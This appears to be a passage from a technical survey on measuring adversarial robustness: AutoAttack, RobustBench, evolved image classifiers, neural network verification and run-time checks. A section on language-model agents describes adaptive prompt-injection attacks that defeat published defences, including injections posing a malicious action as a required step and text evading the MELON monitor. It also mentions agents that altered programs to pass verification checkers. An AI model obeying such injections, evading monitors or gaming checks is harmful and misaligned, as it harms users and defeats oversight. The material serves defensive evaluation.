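*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the loss it usually maximises.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size η as it goes. It first takes an ordinary projected step to a point z, then blends that step with the previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

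The step size η starts at 2ε, so the search can cross the whole permitted region in one step. In a run of 100 iterations, the software checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither η nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

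The usual loss, cross-entropy, is a problem because it depends on the scale of the network's raw outputs, or logits. If the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct label, the network gives that label a probability of about 87%, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no decisions, but the probability of the correct label now rounds to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. The network looks robust but is just as easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking.

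Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ), with the maximum over all labels i other than y

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the classifier misclassifies the image.

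AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims for a particular wrong label t, tried for nine values of t. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t and the denominator z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error, again with nine target labels.
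4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This matters because two attacks with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images, and each attack fails badly on some networks. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under the DLR attack.

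Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding those that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, where it differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. This is strong evidence that researchers who evaluate their own defences tend to use attacks that are too weak, since AutoAttack used the same settings on every network and still beat almost all the original evaluations. AutoAttack remains in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images per model.

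### Where RobustBench stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as its standard test. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 (8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale), the top entry in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Its makers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. A network of the same broad family, trained without any defence, had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

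The newest entries date from 2024, so 73.71% is the best figure submitted, but better ones may be possible now. It also applies to only one kind of alteration. Carlini and colleagues say such limits match real threats poorly, although a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

AutoAttack, like any attack, gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit stronger attacks so that defences don't become adapted to AutoAttack alone. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that worked around its added component reduced this to 73.10%. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also tried altered images made against the network it was built on.

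A network with an unusual activation function, k-Winners-Take-All, shows how far an estimate can fall. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Testing with FAB alone would have suggested that the network was perfectly robust, because FAB didn't fool it on any image it had otherwise classified correctly. But Square Attack cut its accuracy to about 20%, and the full AutoAttack cut it to 18.50%. More restarts then brought it down to 7.40%.

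### DENSER and NSGA-Net under attack

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) applied these methods to five evolved networks trained on CIFAR-10 (one published DENSER network and four NSGA-Net networks) and compared them with WRN-28-10, a hand-designed network. None of the networks had any defence, and neither evolutionary search rewarded robustness, unlike later searches such as NERO-Net.

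The attacker had white-box access and could aim for any wrong label. The limits were 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. These limits are not equivalent, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Iterated attacks used steps of a quarter of the limit. The researchers attacked only images that a network had initially classified correctly but reported accuracy over all 10,000 test images.

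| Network | Clean accuracy | L∞, FGSM | L∞, BIM, 50 iterations | L2, PGD, 50 iterations, 10 restarts | Same L2 attack, limit applied after preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 28.85% | 0.00% | 0.08% | not run |
| DENSER | 93.70% | 16.37% | 0.00% | 18.10% | 18.10% |
| NSGA-M | 96.27% | 35.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.99% |
| NSGA-mA | 97.57% | 52.09% | 0.00% | 0.11% | 40.10% |
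| NSGA-mB | 97.78% | 51.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.38% |
| NSGA-mC | 97.98% | 55.06% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 40.05% |

NSGA-mC is the clearest case. Under the single-step attack it labelled 5,506 of the 10,000 images correctly, almost twice as many as the hand-designed network. Ten random starts cut that to 2,692. Ten iterations of BIM left only two images correctly labelled, and 50 iterations left none. Its apparent advantage over the hand-designed network came entirely from the weakness of the single-step attack. An evolutionary search that measured robustness by FGSM accuracy would therefore have picked NSGA-mC as the best of these six networks.

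DENSER did worst under FGSM, and its accuracy also fell to zero under the iterated L∞ attack. But it kept 18.10% accuracy under the L2 attack, while every other network fell below 0.25%. Valentim and colleagues did not know why and planned to look for a cause in its architecture.

The 18.10% figure is probably too high. Accuracy under BIM fell from 30.76% after 10 iterations to 24.13% after 50 and 21.76% after 100, and adding restarts to the 50-iteration attack lowered it to 18.10%. It was still falling when the experiment ended. The researchers also didn't try a gradient-free attack, which could have shown whether DENSER's gradients were misleading the search.

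The attack software may also have contributed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the network. One of these libraries was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Valentim and colleagues used. If their copy had this fault, some of the attacks counted as failures had in fact fooled DENSER during the search. None of this proves that DENSER has no L2 robustness, but running AutoAttack on the same published weights would be an easy way to find out more.

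Two networks with the same robust accuracy can also fail in different ways. Under the L∞ attack that reduced every network's accuracy to zero, WRN-28-10 labelled most images "bird" or "cat", while DENSER mostly mistook animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. Someone who only cares whether a network mistakes vehicles for animals would need to measure that error separately.

### How rescaling hides a weakness

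The last column of the table comes from the same networks with the same weights. The researchers changed only where they applied the limit.

NSGA-Net's preprocessing subtracts each colour channel's average from an image and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The division stretches the pixel scale roughly fourfold, so a change of 8/255 to an original pixel becomes about 32/255 at the network's first layer. An attacker who works on the stretched image but keeps the limit at 8/255 can change the original pixels by only about 2/255.

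Applying the L2 attack's limit after preprocessing, instead of to the original pixels, raised NSGA-mC's accuracy under attack from 0.21% to 40.05% and NSGA-mA's from 0.11% to 40.10%. DENSER's L2 accuracy stayed at 18.10% because its preprocessing subtracts an average but doesn't stretch the scale. DENSER therefore went from clearly the most robust of the evolved networks under L2 to almost the least. The change was smaller under L∞, where NSGA-mC's accuracy after 50 iterations rose from 0.00% to 6.96%.

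Valentim and colleagues suggest that such preprocessing may harm robustness and that evolutionary searches might vary it. Their experiment shows only that a weaker attack succeeds less often, which would be true of any network. Testing whether rescaling does harm would require training the same network with and without it and attacking both through the original pixels. The lesson for measurement is much firmer, because a mistake of this kind produces a gain of 40 percentage points without any real improvement. In an evolving system, an update to the preprocessing code could produce the same false gain between versions if the attack software applies its limit after that code.

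(Image files store whole numbers, so the researchers also checked whether rounding the altered pixels would undo the attacks. Accuracy changed by less than 0.25 percentage points.)

### Language-model systems

Gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be shifted by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

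Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often by running a fixed collection of old attack prompts. The researchers instead adapted attacks to each defence, using four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker estimates useful changes from the model's internals and converts them back into words.
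- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns which prompts score well.
- A search-based attacker keeps a population of prompts, with a language model suggesting mutations, and is therefore itself evolutionary.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

Each attacker repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result, selects the promising attempts and updates the method. For each defence, the researchers chose one attacker they expected to work instead of running them all.

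| How the defence works | Defence | Result under adaptive automated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds or rearranges instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% success |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
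| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents with tools, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the injection makes the malicious action look like part of carrying out that request.

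An attack on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions that told the model to ignore them during a summarising task, which raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

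Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, since automated judges are also models and can be fooled. This makes their results more credible than many success rates in the field. They deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much the attacks needed. A 95% success rate therefore shows that a defence can be beaten, but not how long it would delay a real attacker with limited computing power. The percentages also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is better than MELON.

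On a selected subset of cases, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Web agents in November 2026

A year later, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to agents that click through websites. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they built 360 test pages from ten real websites. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up, such as a session-expiry notice, with a button that leads to a malicious download, a false login form or a request for permissions. The destination doesn't appear on the screen. They count an agent as compromised only if it completes the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm.

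The adaptive attacker is a language model that receives a description of the defence and, after each attempt, the defence's feedback. It may rewrite the pop-up and change how the pages look over at most ten rounds, but it can't see the defence's weights. The tests covered 11 defence configurations for agents that receive a screenshot and a list of page elements, and ten for agents that see only the screenshot. On average, adaptive attacks compromised the first group 91.99% of the time and the second 91.87%.

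Those averages say less about adaptation than they seem to. Without any defence, the original fixed pages already compromised the two kinds of agent 89.3% and 92.0% of the time, and most defences made no real difference. Averaging the published results for fixed pages gives about 81% and 78%. Adaptation mattered mainly for the few defences that had appeared to work:

| Defence | Agent sees | Fixed pages | Adaptive attack |
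| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard checks, among other things, how visually complex a screenshot is. It had looked effective partly because the screenshots happened to have uniform borders, which pushed most of the test pages below its threshold. Most of that protection disappeared once the attacker could change the pages' appearance. DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, held up better in one setting, but in that setting it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

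Zhang and colleagues then trained a detector on their own attack pages. The compromise rate fell from 87.0% to 0% for agents with access to page elements, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The 87.0% is the earlier result for the fixed pages, so the 0% appears to come from them too. They report no result for an attacker who adapts to the new detector.

All the defended agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so agents built on stronger models may be harder to fool. But the attacks carried over to two other small models without further work, with average compromise rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. Replacing an agent's model may therefore leave it open to attacks optimised against the old version.

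Some defences do better under adaptive attack, at least in their developers' own tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, report that adaptive attacks drove detection by earlier jailbreak detectors towards zero, while their own detector still caught 85%. They designed the attack on their own detector, and Croce and Hein's results for images suggest waiting for an independent test before relying on the 85% figure.

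### Signs that a measurement is too optimistic

Most faulty measurements show signs that a reader can look for. The list below draws mainly on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues and the automatic checks by Pintor and colleagues. Both teams warn that a measurement can pass every check and still be wrong.

- **Iterated attacks do no better than single-step ones.** Many small steps should find at least as many errors as one large step. If they don't, the gradients are probably misleading or the attack code has a fault. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* gives an example below.
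- **Success doesn't rise with the budget.** A larger ε should give more errors, and a large enough one should reduce a ten-label classifier to guessing. With no limit at all, the attacker could simply replace the truck with a frog, so an attack that still fails is broken.
- **Success is still rising when the attack stops.** Doubling the number of iterations should make little difference. Pintor's team flags an attack if its best loss improved by 1% or more of its total range during the last ten steps. DENSER's L2 result deserves this suspicion.
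- **An attack without gradients beats one with them.** The attacker with more information should normally win. The k-Winners-Take-All network failed this test.
- **Nobody adapted the attack to the defence.** *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code. In their replies, Sabre's developers said that they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best existing attack for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They had also left out gradient-free attacks, and explained away the missing advantage of iterated attacks.
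- **The attacks are nearly identical, or the developers trained against them.** BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point, so using both adds little. A network trained on the images from one attack may have learned to resist only that attack.
- **The preprocessing or the units are missing.** A report should state whether the limit applies to the original input, and on what scale. For NSGA-mC under L2, that detail separates 0.21% from 40.05%.
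- **The report omits performance without an attack, or without the defence.** A detector that blocks everything has a perfect attack record. And if a fixed attack rarely works on the undefended agent either, its failure against the defended one is no evidence of protection.

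## Proving limits on what an attacker can do

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound has to come from a certificate. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes the task of certification as deciding whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs, and ψ is the property the output must have. For the example classifier, X could be every version of one truck photograph in which no pixel value has changed by more than 8, and ψ could be the requirement that the label stay "truck". A verifier is software that attempts such proofs, and it returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X that breaks the property), or no answer.

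### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3 and two hidden neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, m = a − b + 0.1, is the score for "truck" minus the score for "frog", so the label is "truck" whenever m is positive. For the unaltered input, a is 0.2, b is 0 and m is 0.3.

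Suppose the attacker may move each input by up to 0.05.

1. x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.55, and x₂ is between 0.25 and 0.35.
2. Before ReLU, the first neuron is between 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10 and 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. The second is between −0.10 and 0.10.
3. After ReLU, a is between 0.10 and 0.30, and b is between 0 and 0.10.
4. m is therefore at least 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.10.

The margin m stays positive, so no permitted alteration changes the label.

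With a limit of 0.1, the same steps put m between −0.1 and 0.5. This range includes negative values, so it doesn't prove the network is robust, even though it is: the true minimum is 0.1. The calculation combines a = 0, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with b = 0.2, which requires x₁ = 0.6, but x₁ can't have both values at once. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, attribute most of this lost precision to "unstable" neurons like the second one, whose range before ReLU includes both negative and positive values. The verifier has to allow for both outcomes of the ReLU, and the error grows from layer to layer.

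Branch and bound recovers the precision by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is negative before ReLU, b is 0 and m = a + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, and m simplifies to 0.9 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1. This simplification is possible because the verifier keeps a formula for each neuron, not only a range. The property holds in both cases, so it is proved. However, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

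### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%) using bound propagation combined with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A two-person team wrote it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

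The table gives the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, for large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
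| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers are harder to bound, and 77 problems stayed open even with a limit of 1/255. An evolutionary search that can choose its own layer types could therefore produce a child no bigger than its parent but much harder to verify. (The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets and removed easy images from them, so these are success rates on difficult cases.)

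Training a network to be easy to verify lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, one such network had 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.34% of images, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The best RobustBench entry, a different network, has a robust accuracy of at most 73.71% at the same limit.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955, which its developer blames on a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. A false proof is worse than a false counterexample because it certifies a fragile network as robust. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that set excludes most images with a known counterexample, so it would rarely expose a false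 proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

For text, the competition used a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes embeddings as input, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts sentences. Each problem defines a box around the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence. The winner solved all 1,080 problems. However, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that makes the embeddings.

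### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network f on each, and returns the most common label, without analysing the network's layers. This procedure defines a new classifier, g, and the certificate applies to g, not to f.

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, set out the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues had proved in 2019. If the top label has a probability of at least p_A under noise, and every other label has at most p_B, then g keeps its label under any alteration with an L2 size of up to

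R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, testers set p_B to 1 − p_A, its worst case, which simplifies the radius to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and the network labels at least 90% of noisy copies "truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. That covers changing each of the 3,072 pixel values by nearly 3 steps out of 255. It doesn't cover every attack within an L∞ limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74.

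Testers have to estimate p_A by sampling. If the model classifies 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies as "truck", testers can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.90. They give no certificate if this lower limit is 0.5 or less. Because it relies on sampling, a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a bound-propagation proof. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also tends to reduce accuracy.

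### Reusing a proof after the network changes

A parent's certificate doesn't apply to its child, because a mutation can break the certified property without changing the score used for selection. Suppose a mutation changes the weight on b in the two-neuron network from −1 to −4, so that m = a − 4b + 0.1. For the unaltered input, b is 0 and m is still 0.3. But an attacker who raises both inputs by 0.05 gets a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and m = −0.1, which flips the label.

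Proving everything again for each child takes a lot of computing time. In Ladner and colleagues' benchmark, which covered 60,000 properties of six networks, 2,994 verification attempts reached the 1,000-second limit. Those attempts alone took about 35 days of computing, and a single DENSER run compares up to 10,000 networks.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reduces the computation needed. It saves the tree of cases from the parent's proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts the child's proof from what remains. In the paper's worked example, a fresh proof took nine bound calculations and IVAN took three. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu. It recalculates the bounds for the child, so the result is a full proof. But the saved tree refers to particular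 neurons, so parent and child must have the same architecture. IVAN can handle a mutation that only alters weights, but not network B's extra convolution layer.

The savings also depend on how much the weights change. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that after a large change, few old results carry over and the search may even take longer. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later tool, Olive, which matches IVAN where the property holds and does clearly better where a counterexample exists. That would suit an admission gate, which needs to reject fragile children quickly.

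Two 2026 papers describe ways to reuse work across many verification problems on one fixed network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* saves combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. Das and colleagues store a proved region at a middle layer, and a later problem needs no further work if its ranges at that layer fit inside the region. Their method was only 1.13 times faster on average than earlier reuse methods. If different problems make different neurons unstable, a region wide enough to cover them all is often too loose to prove anything. These methods help testers certify a frozen version on many images, but they don't transfer a proof to that version's child.

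Differential verification instead proves that the child behaves almost like the parent. *Revisiting Differential Verification* applies it to networks that developers shrink and retrain before deployment. Analysing the two networks separately is too imprecise. With a limit of 0.1, simple intervals put m between −0.1 and 0.5 for the two-neuron network, so two identical copies could appear to differ by up to 0.6. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a method that tracks the difference between the networks through the layers, and for identical copies it gives exactly zero.

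Suppose a mutation changes the weight on b from −1 to −1.5. With the limit of 0.05, the child's margin is then at most 0.05 below the parent's. The parent's margin is at least 0.10, so the child's is at least 0.05 and the label can't change. If the mutation changed the weight to −4 instead, the margin could fall by 0.3, so the parent's proof wouldn't cover the child.

Randomised smoothing can extend a parent network's certificate to a child with a different structure because it uses only the networks' labels. Ugare and colleagues show that if parent and child disagree on at most a share ζ of noisy copies, the child's certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), provided p_A − ζ is above 0.5. In the truck example, a disagreement of at most 5% lowers the probability bound from 0.90 to 0.85 and the certified radius from about 0.64 to about 0.52.

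Measuring disagreement takes fewer samples when disagreement is rare. To estimate the disagreement rate to within 0.5 percentage points, testers need 41,500 samples if the true rate is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. The method cut certification time for one CIFAR-10 network from 2.91 hours to 0.71. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. After 20% of one network's weights were removed, the method was sometimes slower than certifying from scratch.

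The experiments covered only networks with reduced numerical precision or with some weights removed, where average disagreement was often about 1%. DENSER trains each child from scratch, so its children will probably disagree with their parents much more. The loss also accumulates along a lineage. If each generation can disagree with the last on up to 5% of noisy copies, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.50 after eight generations, and the certificate no longer holds. Testers can avoid adding up these worst cases by comparing the newest version directly with the certified ancestor, if they still have it.

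### Restricting what evolution can produce

Proofs of this kind are far from feasible for a whole language-model agent, which may combine a model with billions of parameters with code and memory that keep changing. Developers can instead prove a narrower property that holds for every version of the agent.

*MermaidFlow* (2025) does this for workflows, which it represents as graphs. Each node is an agent or tool with a declared input type and output type, and mutations must respect those types. For example, a mutation may insert a new node between two others only if the new node accepts the first node's output and produces output that the second accepts. The paper states that every permitted mutation turns a valid workflow into another valid workflow. By induction, all descendants of a valid workflow are also valid.

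This is the inductive argument for an admission gate, applied to a much weaker property than robustness. "Valid" means that types match, roles are allowed and the graph is connected. A mutation may still rewrite a node's prompt. In the accounts agent, evolution could insert a node that takes a payment record, replaces the account number and outputs a payment record, and the workflow would still be valid because the types match. The guarantee also holds only if evolution cannot edit the list of types or the program that checks them.

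### Admitting only candidates with a proof

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, let users specify what an agent must do. The specification has a precondition Φ, which describes valid inputs, and a postcondition Ψ, which describes acceptable outputs. The system may admit an agent f only with a proof that

for all x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x))

The obstacle is that nobody can predict what a language model inside the agent will return. SEVerA wraps each model call in a contract:

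1. The model proposes an output.
2. A checker tests it against the contract.
3. If it fails, the wrapper asks for another output.
4. If no proposal passes, the wrapper returns the output of a fallback program that provably meets the contract.

A planning model then writes a program around these wrapped calls in a language such as Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. The verifier uses only the contracts, so its proof holds whatever weights the models have. Later training can improve the agent without invalidating the proof, whereas a network certificate would have to be recomputed.

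SEVerA had no violations on any of its four kinds of task. It also outperformed earlier systems, with 97.0% of programs verified on one benchmark against 86.9% for the best alternative. With a small open model, it completed 52.6% of airline customer service tasks. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke company rules in 68% to 76% of interactions.

A result of zero violations covers only what the specification states. In earlier work on program verification, agents that were supposed to add annotations to a program changed the program itself, for example by altering a variable's starting value. The checkers compared text and missed these changes. A proof based on such a checker would have been valid but useless. SEVerA catches the changes by comparing the programs' syntax trees instead, but someone first had to discover that agents were making them.

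The accounts agent has the same problem. If the contract only requires a correctly formatted payment file with the right total, a tool that pays the attacker would pass. Requiring every account number to match the supplier register would block that payment, unless the attacker can also change the register. When nobody can specify every requirement that matters, the gate also needs statistical tests.

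### Checking actions at run time

The company could make the same comparison just before the payment file goes to the bank. It would then need to establish only that this check is correct, that every payment passes through it, and that the agent cannot alter it. It would not need to prove anything about the agent itself, however the agent changes.

SEVerA's customer-service agents use a checker of this kind from an earlier system, Agent-C. The checker takes the record of tool calls so far and checks whether the next one follows the rules, such as a requirement to confirm a customer's identity before opening an account. It uses the whole record because the same action can be acceptable after one series of steps and forbidden after another.

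A run-time check can miss harm that its rules don't cover. Checking that account numbers match, for example, won't stop the agent from paying a genuine supplier twice. An evolved tool might also send a file to the bank by a route that avoids the check, much as skills from Hermes's background review avoided its scanner. The check therefore has to run where the bank accepts payments, not inside the tool that normally sends them.

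Keeping the check fixed depends partly on ordinary computer security. If the agent's own tools can write to the folder that holds the checker, one accepted update can disable the checker for every later version. The company should run the checker under a separate account, keep the supplier register there too, and give the agent no permission to change either. Testers should then test this separation by trying to get the agent to create a tool that edits the rules, replaces the register or obtains the bank credentials.

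## When robustness is the quality selected for

DENSER and NSGA-Net selected networks for accuracy, and an iterated L∞ attack reduced the accuracy of every evolved network tested to zero. One remedy is to add an attack test to the fitness function, so that candidates that resist the attack have more descendants. But selection favours anything that raises the score, including exploiting a weakness in the test, so the score becomes a less reliable measure of robustness once the search depends on it.

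### How NERO-Net scores robustness

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) added robustness to the fitness function of a later version of DENSER. Each of its five runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 100 generations and started from a published NSGA-Net architecture and mutated copies of it. Earlier tests had suggested that this architecture was somewhat resistant to simple attacks. In each generation, the software made four mutated offspring of the current best network, trained them, and kept the best of the five networks, including the parent.

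Every candidate was trained for 10 to 30 minutes without adversarial training, so that any robustness would come from the architecture. Of the 50,000 training images, 43,000 were used to train the network, 3,500 to decide when to stop training, and 3,500 to measure fitness. The search did not use the 10,000 test images.

Fitness combined two figures. C is clean accuracy, and A is the share of correctly labelled images that the network still labels correctly after FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, with a limit of 8/255:

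F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A)

This is a weighted harmonic mean. The researchers set β to 4, which gives clean accuracy 16 times the weight of adversarial accuracy. They selected on clean accuracy alone until the population's average reached 80%, so that the search had decent networks before the attacks began.

The best network of all five runs had a clean accuracy of 87.49% and an adversarial accuracy of 33.25%:

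F = 17 × 0.8749 × 0.3325 / (0.8749 + 16 × 0.3325) = 0.7983

At this point, another percentage point of clean accuracy would add about 0.008 to the score, and another point of adversarial accuracy about 0.003. Adversarial accuracy affects the score much more when it is very low. With the same clean accuracy but only 1% adversarial accuracy, the score would be 0.14.

The search raised the best networks' adversarial accuracy by an average of more than 18 percentage points between the first generations after the switch and the last, while their clean accuracy settled around 80%. Small changes to a network's design affected adversarial accuracy much less predictably than clean accuracy, so a robust parent network could easily produce fragile offspring.

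### The winner under stronger attacks

The researchers then trained the winning architecture from scratch, ten times with ordinary training and ten with adversarial training. They did the same with the NSGA-Net architecture that the search started from, and the table compares the two. The figures under attack count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net (ancestor) | NERO-Net (evolved) |
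| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No attack | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary | L∞, FGSM (used for selection) | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary | L∞, PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Ordinary | L2, PGD, 20 steps | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial | No attack | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | L∞, FGSM | 64.93% | 60.09% |
| Adversarial | L∞, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial | L2, two of AutoAttack's four attacks | 60.79% | 70.98% |

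With ordinary training, the evolved network beat its ancestor by 8 percentage points under FGSM, but PGD defeated both almost completely. Replacing the FGSM figure in the fitness formula with the PGD figure would lower the retrained network's score from 0.89 to 0.02. Valentim and colleagues say that calling this network robust would be misleading.

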